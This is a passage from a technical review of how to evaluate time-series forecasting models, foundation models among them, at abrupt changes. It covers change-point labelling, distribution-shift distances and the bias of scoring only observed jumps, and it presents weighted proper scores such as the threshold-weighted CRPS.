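The cost $\mathcal C$ measures how badly a segment fits a simple description, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each additional change. Without the penalty, the best solution would usually make every value its own segment. For changes in level, the usual cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. *Interactive Change Point Detection using optimisation approach and Bayesian statistics* (Gedda, Beilina and Tan, 2021) also describes costs that use distances from the median, respond to changes in variance, or detect changes in slope by fitting a straight line to each segment.

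The search works through the series from left to right. If $F(v)$ is the lowest total for the first $v$ values, then

$$F(v)=\min_{u<v}\big\{F(u)+\mathcal C(y_{u+1:v})+\beta\big\},\qquad F(0)=-\beta$$

so the best division up to step $v$ consists of the best division up to some earlier step $u$ and one more segment. PELT saves time by permanently dropping a candidate $u$ as soon as $F(u)+\mathcal C(y_{u+1:v})\ge F(v)$, because from then on a last change at $v$ will always be at least as good as one at $u$. (This form of the rule holds for the usual costs, such as squared distances.) The result is still exact.

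Common formulas set the penalty to $2p$ or $p\log n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters that each change adds and $n$ is the number of observations. These formulas assume that the cost is twice the negative log-likelihood, so if the cost is a sum of squared distances, the tester has to multiply the penalty by the variance of the noise. With a low penalty, the method marks noise and spikes as changes, while a high penalty makes it merge segments that differ. If the cost assumes a constant level within each segment, the method splits a slow trend into steps and marks false jumps between them. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that finds the segments for a range of penalties, so testers can see which changes remain when the penalty varies.

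PELT's labels are outcome-based because it uses the values after a change to detect it. Testers can get advance labels by rerunning PELT at each forecast origin on only the data up to that point, but then few values are available for detecting changes in the last few steps.

**Bayesian online detection.** Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, designed their method for decisions in real time. After each new value, it updates the probability of every possible run length $r_t$, the time since the last change. Let $\pi_r$ be the probability of the new value if it continues a run of length $r$, and let $1/\lambda$ be the chance of a change at any step. The run either grows or ends:

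$$P(r_t=r+1,\,y_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1}=r,\,y_{1:t-1})\,\pi_r\,\Big(1-\frac1\lambda\Big)$$

$$P(r_t=0,\,y_{1:t})=\sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\,y_{1:t-1})\,\pi_r\,\frac1\lambda$$

Dividing by the sum over all run lengths gives the probabilities. The probability of $r_t=0$ is exactly $1/\lambda$ whatever the data, so the label has to use the probability of a short run instead, for example one of at most five steps.

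The parameter $\lambda$ is the expected number of steps between changes. Adams and MacKay used 250 for daily stock returns and 1,000 for weekly counts of mining disasters. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller $\lambda$ makes the detector more sensitive. If a value is 50 times more probable when a new segment has just begun than when the old one continues, the probability of a change rises to about 17% with $\lambda=250$ and 5% with $\lambda=1{,}000$. A second such value raises these probabilities to about 91% and 71%. The detector therefore usually needs a few values after the change. It can mark forecasts whose context window contains a recent change, but it can't predict a change in the horizon. It also assumes that values within a segment are independent draws from one distribution. Electricity load with a daily cycle badly violates this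 assumption, so the tester should remove the seasonal pattern first or expect false alarms every evening.

Segments can also be marked with an older alarm, the tracking signal, which is a model's smoothed signed error divided by its smoothed absolute error. It approaches 1 or −1 when recent errors all have the same sign. The signal labels segments in advance, but it is computed from each model's own errors, so every model gets its own segments. A comparison of models would need the signal from one common reference forecast. In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) used the signal to decide when to choose a new model for each of 47,982 monthly series. On average, this was no more accurate than choosing new models equally often on a fixed schedule.

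**Known dates.** Bishi and colleagues mark weekends and off-peak hours by timestamp, which requires no detector and can be done before the forecast is made. But a listed date may bring no change, a change may begin a day early, and the list will omit unplanned events. Testers also have to check that the date was public when the forecast was made. Adams and MacKay marked three events on their plot of stock returns from 1972 to 1975, including the start of the OPEC oil embargo on 19 October 1973, which nobody could have listed a year earlier. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) criticise researchers who defend a detector by matching its output to known events afterwards. Such matches are weak evidence because, over three years, some news event will fall close to almost any date.

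### One series, two sets of segments

The following series has a one-off spike at step 5 and a gradual, lasting rise from step 9 on. The first method marks the largest 15% of the step-to-step differences. The second method is PELT, using squared distances from the mean and a penalty of either 30 or 10. It marks the first step of each new segment.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
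|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Difference | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest differences | | | | | × | × | | | | | | | | |
| PELT, penalty 30 | | | | | | | | | | × | | | | |
| PELT, penalty 10 | | | | | × | × | | | | × | | | | |

With no change, the cost of the series is 120.9. One change at step 10 reduces it to 54.8, and adding the penalty of 30 brings the total to 84.8. Two more changes, at steps 5 and 6, would isolate the spike and reduce the cost to 8.6, but three penalties bring the total to 98.6, so PELT marks only the change at step 10. At a penalty of 10, the totals are 64.8 for one change and 38.6 for three, so PELT marks all three. PELT switches from one change to three when the penalty falls below about 23.

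The percentile rule and PELT with a penalty of 30 have no step in common. Now suppose that testers forecast three steps ahead from every origin from step 3 on, and put a forecast into the segment if its horizon includes a marked step. The percentile rule selects the forecasts from steps 3, 4 and 5, and PELT those from steps 7, 8 and 9. The table compares two simple forecasts on them:

| Segment | MAE, last value repeated | MAE, median of the last three values |
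|---|---|---|
| Percentile rule | 4.44 | 2.11 |
| PELT, penalty 30 | 3.33 | 3.67 |

In the first segment, the median ignores the spike and is clearly the better forecast. In the second, it is slow to follow the rise and is the worse forecast. A paper could label both segments "abrupt changes", even though they lead to opposite conclusions about which forecast is better.

Human judgement doesn't settle the matter either. Van den Burg and Williams had five people mark the changes in each of 37 real series, without showing them dates, values or the names of the series. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true changes detected. A detection counts as correct if it falls within five steps of a change a person marked. That margin is generous for a forecasting test. In the series above, the percentile rule's mark on the spike at step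 6 would count as a correct detection of the rise at step 10.

People often disagree about where a series changes, even when some margin is allowed. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), 11 annotators marked 5,781 changes in 174 series. The other annotators of the same series all marked a change within five steps in 24% of cases, and none did in 22%. They disagreed mostly on series they found difficult. Detectors' results also depend heavily on their settings. Costa and colleagues tested 12 detectors on 1,500 series of software performance data from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB, which 14 experts had labelled. Optimal tuning raised F1 by 28% on average. People who test forecasting models usually have no expert labels for tuning a detector, so the best protection is to fix the settings in advance and repeat the test with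 other settings.

### Distance as a guide to failing segments

Instead of searching for jumps, testers could measure how much each part of the data differs from the rest and test the most unusual parts first. A common measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of values:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|\,du$$

Here $F_\mu^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the first set and $F_\nu^{-1}(u)$ is that of the second. For two sets of equal size, the distance is the average gap between values of the same rank after sorting. For example, the distance between {10, 12, 14} and {15, 11, 19} is 3, because the gaps after sorting are 1, 3 and 5. The distance does not depend on the order of the values in time, so it is zero between (10, 30, 10, 30) and (10, 10, 30, 30), although only the second looks like a single lasting jump.

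Bishi and colleagues tested whether this distance identifies the conditions in which foundation models fail. Their doubt about it rests on a step at the start of many such models. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of each context window and divides by its standard deviation before it forecasts, and reverses this afterwards. Let $\bar x$ be the mean of the context window $x$ and $s_x>0$ its standard deviation, so that the network receives the normalised window $z=(x-\bar x)/s_x$. If $g$ stands for everything that the network does with it, the forecast is

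$$f(x)=\bar x+s_x\,g(z)$$

Now multiply every value in the window by $a>0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\bar x+b$ and the standard deviation $a s_x$. The normalised window doesn't change, because

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\bar x+b)}{a s_x}=\frac{x-\bar x}{s_x}=z$$

The network therefore computes the same $g(z)$, and

$$f(ax+b)=(a\bar x+b)+a s_x\,g(z)=a\big(\bar x+s_x\,g(z)\big)+b=a f(x)+b$$

Suppose the context and future values both rise by $b$. The forecast also rises by $b$, so the error stays the same: $|(y+b)-(f(x)+b)|=|y-f(x)|$. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new values is $|b|$. For example, if a road carries 500 more vehicles per quarter-hour at all times, the distance is 500, but a forecast error of 12 vehicles does not change.

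The released models behave almost exactly as the proof predicts. When Bishi and colleagues doubled all values in a window, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. Adding 1,000 changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. TimesFM 2.5, which normalises slightly differently, using running means and standard deviations, deviated by less than one part in a million.

The proof requires the whole context window and the future to shift by the same amount, which happens long after a change. If a series jumps by $b$ just after the origin, the context and the forecast don't change but the true values do, so a forecast that would have been exact is wrong by $|b|$. If the jump lies within the context window, normalisation doesn't remove it. The window 10, 11, 10, 11, 30, 31 has a mean of about 17, and after normalisation it still contains a step, to which the network may respond well or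 badly. The proof therefore explains why an old change of level can be harmless, but it doesn't apply to the hours around the change.

### Nine shifts in traffic data

The experiment used three datasets with 1,248 road sensors in total. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds every five minutes, and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts every 15 minutes. For each dataset, Bishi and colleagues compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak hours with peak hours, and the sensors in one area with those elsewhere. This makes nine settings. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 forecast 12 steps ahead in all of them. The table gives the distance and the change in each model's MAE:

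| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (mph) | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other area | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY (mph) | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other area | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
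| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other area | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In every dataset, the shift to off-peak hours has the largest distance, and both models become more accurate. The shift to weekends in LargeST-SD has the smallest distance in that dataset, but it is the only shift in time that makes both models less accurate. The increase in error for TimesFM is uncertain, because the interval from resampling days includes zero. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between distance and change in error is −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. The difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) do no better, and neither does the Wasserstein distance computed after normalising each window.

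The correlation is probably negative because absolute error shrinks when traffic falls, not because larger shifts help the models. If traffic falls to half its usual level, the distance is large, and by the formula above the absolute error also halves. Bishi and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss of skill relative to the historical average, a simple forecast from past averages. The correlation then disappears (+0.02), so the distance is uninformative here. But with only nine settings, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship.

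The weekend failure survives the check. On LargeST-SD weekends, the historical average had an MAE of 21.6 vehicles, against 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. The order of the models changed as well. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models in the same order, $n_c$, and those in the opposite order, $n_d$:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d}$$

For five of the nine shifts, the ranking stayed the same ($\tau = 1$). For LargeST-SD weekends, $\tau$ fell to 0.333 because 5 of the 15 pairs among the six ranked models switched order. Chronos-2 fell from second place to fifth. Weekday errors would have been a poor basis for choosing a weekend model, and the distance would not have revealed the problem.

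Almost all of the increase in error occurred on Saturdays. Compared with weekdays, Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays and 2% higher on Sundays, while TimesFM's was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays. The length of the context window may be one reason. On Saturday morning, the 128-hour window contains no earlier Saturday, while on Sunday it includes all of Saturday. This can't be the full explanation, because the windows for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY cover only 43 hours and the models didn't fail this way on weekends there. Perhaps speeds are easier than counts to forecast without an earlier example, because they stay near the speed limit on quiet days. Bishi and colleagues tried several repairs, but none made a single frozen model reliable on weekends.

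These results come from only two models and only traffic data. Apart from the comparisons between areas, which involve no change over time, they cover regimes that recur every day or week. The most important limitation for abrupt changes is that a forecast counted as weekend or off-peak only if all 12 of its steps fell within that period. This excluded every forecast whose horizon crossed a boundary, such as the start or end of the rush hour. The experiment shows that distance is a poor guide to steady conditions that differ from the usual ones, but whether distance would help find failures during a switch remains untested.

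### Distances between whole datasets

Earlier evidence seemed more favourable. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, trained models on one dataset, tested them on 30, and found a correlation above 0.60 between test error and distance from the training data. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to windows of 48 steps from each dataset and computed the Wasserstein distance between these distributions. Unlike the distance in the traffic experiment, this one partly reflects the order of values, because it includes how each step in a window varies with the others.

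Bishi and colleagues see no contradiction, because they expect differences in level and scale to matter more between datasets than within one. That explains only part of the discrepancy, since Chen and colleagues had rescaled every dataset to values between 0 and 1. Two other differences seem at least as important. Chen and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset, so an unfamiliar one was much harder for it than for a foundation model trained on many. Also, the correlation of 0.60 comes from two training datasets that they chose as representative, one of traffic and one of electricity use. When they trained on hourly Uber trips, the correlation was negative.

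A larger test found weaker correlations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISC*, fine-tuned two foundation models, Time-MoE and Lag-Llama, on one dataset at a time from a collection of 46. They then measured the errors on the other datasets, before and after further training on the new dataset. On the 14 datasets reserved for the final test, the errors' average correlations with the Wasserstein distance were 0.45 for Time-MoE and 0.36 for Lag-Llama before further training, and 0.52 and 0.01 after it. A different measure had the highest correlation in each of these four cases, and none of those measures was the Wasserstein distance. Even these correlations may overstate how well distance predicts a mismatch, because some datasets are hard to forecast whatever the model has trained on.

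Liu and colleagues' method combines several distances and reaches an average correlation of 0.60. It learns how to weight the distances from forecast errors on 32 other datasets, so testers can use it only after measuring many errors directly.

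## Why scoring only the changes that happened misleads

When changes are labelled by outcome, averaging each model's errors over them favours models that predict changes too often, because the average leaves out every case in which a model predicted a change and none came. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the general problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*: if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by predicting one every time. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 over the lack of a warning, and the country's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

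Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$ and noise:

$$Y\mid\mu\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N(0,1-\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac23$$

The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts it. A second forecaster knows nothing and always forecasts 0. The "extremist" knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it every time. These are their errors over 10,000 outcomes, and over only the largest 5% of them:

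| Forecast | MAE, all | MSE, all | MAE, largest 5% | MSE, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ($\mu$) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist ($\mu+2.5$) | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. An outcome reaches the top 5% partly because $\mu$ was high and partly because the noise was high. In this set-up, $\mu$ averages a third of the outcome. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, so the perfect forecasts for them average 0.69, which is too low by about 1.4. The extremist's forecasts for them average 3.19, which is too high by about 1.1.

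The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extremes too. Selecting cases by outcome therefore misleads most when changes are hard to foresee, as accidents and many price spikes are.

### A road that may jam

Consider again the motorway at 6:45 in the morning. Suppose that the speed will stay at 60 mph with probability 0.8 or fall to 15 mph with probability 0.2, and that nothing in the history tells us more. The table gives the CRPS of three forecasts, which for a single number is just the absolute error:

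| Forecast | Speed stays at 60 | Speed falls to 15 | Average over all mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| Always 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| 80% on 60, 20% on 15 | 1.8 | 28.8 | 7.2 |

No forecast can have a better expected score than the true distribution in the last row. But if a tester scores only the mornings with a jam, the true distribution gets 28.8, while a forecaster who says 15 every day, and is wrong on four days out of five, gets a perfect 0. A forecast of 60 has an error of 45 on those mornings, but that isn't evidence of a mistake, because 60 has the lowest expected absolute error of any single number.

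Prediction intervals have the same problem. If the chance of a jam were 4%, the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles would both be 60, so a correct 90% interval would miss every jam.

Much of the recent evidence on foundation models comes from segments chosen by what later happened in them. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort forecast periods by the speeds that later occurred, and report an error of about 11 mph in transitions, against 3 mph overall. Bishi and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, cite this result as a reason to doubt that good averages mean reliable forecasts, but they don't mention how the segments were chosen. The transition error alone doesn't show that the models are bad, because many of the changes in that segment may have been unforeseeable.

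A label can depend on the outcome even if the change happened before the forecast. Suppose a series jumps from 10 to 30, and that in the past half of such jumps lasted and half were one-off spikes. A tester runs PELT on the whole series and keeps only the jumps it marks as lasting changes of level. On these, a model that always forecasts 30 has a CRPS of 0, while a model that correctly gives 10 and 30 a 50% chance each has a CRPS of 5. Over all jumps, including spikes, the first model averages 10 and the second averages 5. To avoid favoring the first model, the tester has to include every jump that looked the same at the forecast origin.

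### Why multiplying by the outcome fails

It may seem safer to keep all cases and multiply each score by a weight that depends on the outcome, such as 1 for a jam and 0 otherwise. This changes nothing in the ranking, since it only divides the restricted sum by a different number of cases. Smoother weights don't solve the problem either. Let $S_0$ be a proper score, $g$ the true density of the outcome and $w(y)\ge0$ the weight. Then the expected weighted score of a forecast $F$ is

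$$\mathbb E\big[w(Y)\,S_0(F,Y)\big]=\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy=c\int h(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy$$

with $c=\int w(y)g(y)\,dy$ and $h(y)=w(y)g(y)/c$. The last integral is the expected score in a world where outcomes follow $h$ instead of $g$. Because $S_0$ is proper, the best forecast in that world is $h$. A forecaster who believes $g$ therefore gets a better expected score by reporting $h$, which exaggerates whatever the weight emphasises.

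On the motorway, with a weight of 1 for jams and 0 otherwise, $h$ puts all its probability on 15. The true chance of a jam appears only in the factor $c=0.2$, which is the same for every forecast. Predicting a jam every day would still score best even if jams occurred on one morning in a thousand.

### Rankings that reversed

Lerch and colleagues found such reversals in real economic forecasts. They compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011, including a simple autoregression with fixed coefficients and constant noise, and a model that let both drift over time. For growth four quarters ahead, the drifting model had the better CRPS, 0.329 against 0.359. But on the roughly 10% of quarters in which the economy grew by less than 0.1%, the simple model looked better, with 0.870 against 0.970. Even more oddly, on quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to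 forecast inflation better a year ahead than one quarter ahead.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES was generally the best when only the records that occurred were scored. It missed 47% of the heat records, while Aurora missed 73%. But HRES also predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, and 65% of its predictions were false alarms. Aurora predicted 62% fewer than occurred, and only 29% of its predictions were false alarms. A score restricted to observed records counts the misses and ignores the false alarms, so it favours HRES.

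Biegert and colleagues attribute the AI models' cautious forecasts to training on squared or absolute error. Such training also leads time series models to leave unlikely jumps out of their forecasts.

### Selecting cases in advance

The simplest remedy is to select cases using only information available when the forecast is made. On the motorway, the tester would include every morning on which traffic looked the way it did at 6:45, whether or not a jam followed. The three forecasts then have average scores of 7.2, 9 and 36, which rank them correctly. This selection is fair because the best forecast for each case is still the true distribution given what was known at the time.

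Lerch and colleagues add that a tester can safely select cases by the forecast. If a model gives a 20% chance of a jam on 100 mornings, about 20 of those mornings should have one. Comparing two models on cases selected by their own forecasts is riskier. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that tests two rainfall systems, A and B, only on hours for which at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. If B's operators see A's forecast first, they can add a favourable case to the test by forecasting 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If the agency selects hours by A's forecasts alone, A's operators can avoid the test by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

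Nobody adjusts a frozen foundation model's forecasts in this way, but bias can still arise unintentionally. The cases where model A predicts a jump include those where it erred towards one, so comparing models on only these cases tends to put A at a disadvantage. It is better to select cases using the recent history or a separate reference forecast.

Segments chosen by advance labels can still hide failures at jumps. If only 2% of the selected windows contain a jump, the other 98% dominate the segment's average, just as calm windows dominate the overall average. A better label can reduce this problem, but there may be no better label for changes that give no warning. Testers then need a score that emphasises large changes without selecting cases by outcome.

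### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The CRPS adds up squared errors in probability over all possible values $z$. The threshold-weighted version gives some of these values more weight than others:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

If we care about speeds below 30 mph, we set $w(z)=1$ for $z<30$ and 0 elsewhere. The true distribution has $F(z)=0.2$ between 15 and 30. If the speed falls to 15, the indicator is 1 over this stretch of 15 mph, and the score is $15\times0.8^2=9.6$. If the speed stays at 60, the indicator is 0 there, and the score is $15\times0.2^2=0.6$. The table adds a forecaster who exaggerates the risk and says 50%:

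| Forecast | Speed stays at 60 | Speed falls to 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| 20% chance of a jam (true) | 0.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% chance of a jam | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Always 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |

If a forecast gives the jam a probability of $p$, its average score is $15\,(0.2(1-p)^2+0.8p^2)$, which is lowest at $p=0.2$. The exaggerated forecast scores better on mornings with a jam, but this improvement is smaller in total than the harm to its score on the other mornings.

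The score stays proper because it weights values $z$ rather than cases, so every morning is scored whether or not the traffic jammed. For any fixed $z$, the squared term scores the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and the true probability gives the lowest expected value. If we multiply these terms by weights chosen in advance and add them up, the true distribution still gives the lowest expected total.

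*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), a guide to software for such scores, describes a shortcut in general form. To score speeds below 30, for example, the tester replaces every value above 30 with 30, in both the forecast and the outcome, and computes the ordinary CRPS. This is easy to do with current foundation models, since the tester can cap the predicted quantiles and the true value at the threshold and then average the pinball losses as usual.

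*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for rain radar. Where there is no rain, the radar values go down to −32.5 decibels, and differences among these values dominate the ordinary CRPS even though they are irrelevant to rainfall. The paper therefore raises all values below 10 decibels to 10 before scoring.

A fixed threshold of 30 mph emphasises all low speeds, including those on a road that has been jammed for an hour. To emphasise sudden drops, the tester can set the threshold relative to the last speed before the origin, for example 20 mph below it. The threshold then varies between cases, but the score remains proper because the tester knows each threshold before the outcome. To emphasise jumps in either direction, the tester can give a weight of 1 to all values at least 20 mph from that last speed.

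As *Beyond the record* (2026) points out for weather records, a threshold-weighted score cannot distinguish two forecasts that differ only on the unweighted side of the threshold, so the ordinary CRPS is still needed alongside it. If the weight covers an interval in the middle of the range, the score also depends on how much probability the forecast puts above and below that interval, according to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022).

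### Censored likelihood

Another widely used score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Its weighted version, the censored likelihood score, is

$$\text{CSL}(F,y)=-w(y)\log f(y)-\big(1-w(y)\big)\log\Big(1-\int w(z)f(z)\,dz\Big)$$

where $f$ is the forecast density. With a weight of 1 for speeds below 30 and 0 elsewhere, a jam brings in only the first term, the usual logarithmic score. On any other morning only the second term counts, and it depends on the total probability that the forecast gave to speeds of 30 or more. How the forecast spreads that probability makes no difference.

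In the motorway example, we use probabilities in place of densities. A forecast that gives a jam its true probability of 20% scores $-\log 0.2=1.61$ when there is a jam and $-\log 0.8=0.22$ otherwise, or 0.50 on average. The exaggerated forecast of 50% scores 0.69 every time. "Always 60" gets an infinitely bad score at the first jam, and so does "always 15" on the first morning without one.

The related conditional likelihood score leaves out the essential second term and evaluates only the forecast's distribution *within* the region of interest. A forecast that gives a 1% chance of a jam would score the same as one that gives 99%, provided both predict a speed of 15 if there is a jam. *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends censoring over conditioning.

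For foundation models, the threshold-weighted CRPS is usually more practical than the logarithmic score, because many of these models output quantiles and no density. If a model's lowest quantile is the 0.01 quantile and it lies above 30 mph, the tester knows that the model gave a jam a probability below 1%, but not whether that probability was 0.9% or zero. This difference can change the logarithmic score greatly but hardly affects the CRPS.

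### Scores for point forecasts

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the evaluation of single-number forecasts, but Taggart found one. A scoring function is consistent for a quantity such as the mean if forecasting that quantity gives the best expected score. Taggart splits consistent scoring functions into parts that emphasise different ranges of values, and each part is also consistent.

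For absolute error, the capping is the same as before. The part for speeds below 30 is $|\min(x,30)-\min(y,30)|$ for a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, so "always 60" averages 3 and "always 15" averages 12. Suppose dispatchers each reroute their trucks when the forecast falls below a threshold they have chosen. The score is the width of the range of thresholds below 30 at which the forecast leads to a different decision than the actual speed would have.

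For squared error, the part for values above a threshold $a$ is

$$S_a(x,y)=(y-a)_+^2-(x-a)_+^2-2(y-x)(x-a)_+$$

where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Taggart tested it on 10,000 simulated cases. System A was more accurate for low values and system B for high ones, and their MSEs, 4.14 and 4.02, were statistically indistinguishable. Split at a threshold of 10, the lower part was 0.61 for A and 2.65 for B, and the upper part 3.53 for A and 1.36 for B. The split recovered a difference that the average had hidden, without selecting cases by outcome.

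However, a consistent score may not weight errors the way users would. With a price threshold of \$100, a forecast of \$90 and an outcome of \$110 is a miss, and $S_a$ is 100. A forecast of \$110 and an outcome of \$90 is a false alarm, and $S_a$ is 300. The ordinary squared error is 400 in both cases, but its upper part, $S_a$, is three times as large for the false alarm. A grid operator for whom a missed spike is more expensive than a false alarm would want the miss to have the larger penalty.

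When Biegert and colleagues used Taggart's score in the weather comparison, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and false alarms made up 86% of its score for heat. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which should include extremes about as often as they occur. It was never meant to forecast the mean. So the restricted score favoured the model that predicted records freely, while Taggart's favoured models trained to predict the mean. After a statistical correction for such differences, the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, corrected forecasts for 2020 in a similar way and then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. AI models scored better in most settings, particularly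 GraphCast and another called FuXi.

### Do weighted scores help to tell models apart?

Lerch and colleagues accept that these weighted scores are proper, but doubt that they make it easier to detect which of two forecasts is better. Neyman and Pearson proved that if one of the forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the likelihoods of all the data, which amounts to using the ordinary logarithmic score. In simulations where both forecasts were wrong, the weighted scores had no consistent advantage either.

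They also found that with 100 observations from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, tests with a high threshold increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too light. If no outcome falls in the emphasised region, the forecast that gave the region less probability gets the better score. In the motorway example, there is an 11% chance of ten mornings in a row without a jam. In a test over such a period, "always 60" scores a perfect 0, while the true distribution scores 0.6 each day. A weighted score is fair on average over many tests, but a single test period with few or no jumps still favours models that give jumps too little probability.

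Holzmann and Klar (2017) replied in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that weighted scores serve a different purpose. Someone who cares only about large losses doesn't want a forecast's performance on ordinary days to affect the comparison. In the simulations in which Lerch and colleagues compared two wrong forecasts, both were correct outside the region of interest, so there were no errors there for the weighting to exclude. Holzmann and Klar compared a forecast that had an error in the left tail with one that had a mirror-image error in the right tail. Unweighted scores did not distinguish them, while weighted scores that emphasised the right side favoured the forecast that was correct there much more often. They also proved that, among tests based on scores that do not depend on the shape of the forecast outside the region, the one based on censored likelihood is the most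 powerful.

They found the same pattern in the daily returns of Deutsche Bank shares. They compared two versions of a standard volatility model, one with symmetric and one with skewed shocks. The ordinary logarithmic score showed no significant difference between them, with a test statistic of −0.39 (values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level). With the censored likelihood, the skewed version was significantly better for large losses (2.38). The symmetric version did better for gains, but the difference was just short of significant (−1.93).

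Holzmann and Klar's argument seems more relevant to tests of abrupt changes. No forecasting model matches the true distribution exactly, and the concern is that models that do well in calm periods do badly at jumps. But jumps are rare, so the warning about empty regions applies fully. A threshold that a few dozen outcomes cross is more useful than one crossed only in the worst crisis on record.

### What outcome-based segments are still good for

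Outcome-based segments are still useful for diagnosis because they show how a model fails at the jumps that happened. It may have given a jump no probability, reacted a few steps late, or predicted the right direction but too small a change. A count of false alarms, like the one for the weather models, adds the errors that these segments leave out.

Scores on the changes can also support a comparison if the tester reports the overall scores alongside them and includes a simple baseline. If the baseline does just as badly on the changes, the large error may only reflect how hard they were to predict. In the traffic study by Wang and colleagues, a forecast drawn from each sensor's own history had about the same average error in transitions as the foundation models. If the baseline does better on the changes, comparing the overall scores shows how much accuracy it gives up to do so. For example,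 "always 15" beats every other forecast on jams, but its overall error is four times that of "always 60".

A model that does better both on the changes and on all other cases is better on average, however the cases are labelled. A model that does better on the changes but worse elsewhere, like model B in the earlier comparison with model A, is harder to judge. B may have detected signs of a coming change, or it may have predicted changes too often. If it predicted them too often, false alarms should account for much of its extra error in calm windows.

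## Scores for a segment: error, delay, worst cases and interval coverage

Once the segments are fixed, the tester chooses what to measure in them. A model can be inaccurate at changes, adjust slowly afterwards, make rare but very large errors, or produce prediction intervals that are too narrow. A score that detects one of these faults can miss the others.

### Segment error, and what to divide it by

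The segment MAE shows how large the misses are, but not whether a better model would have avoided them. Testers often divide it by the error in calm periods:

$$\text{ratio}_S=\frac{\text{MAE}_S}{\text{MAE}_{\text{calm}}}$$

A high ratio can mean that the model is weak at changes, but also that changes are hard for every model, or that this one is unusually good in calm periods. Segment skill uses the error of a simple reference forecast on the same cases instead:

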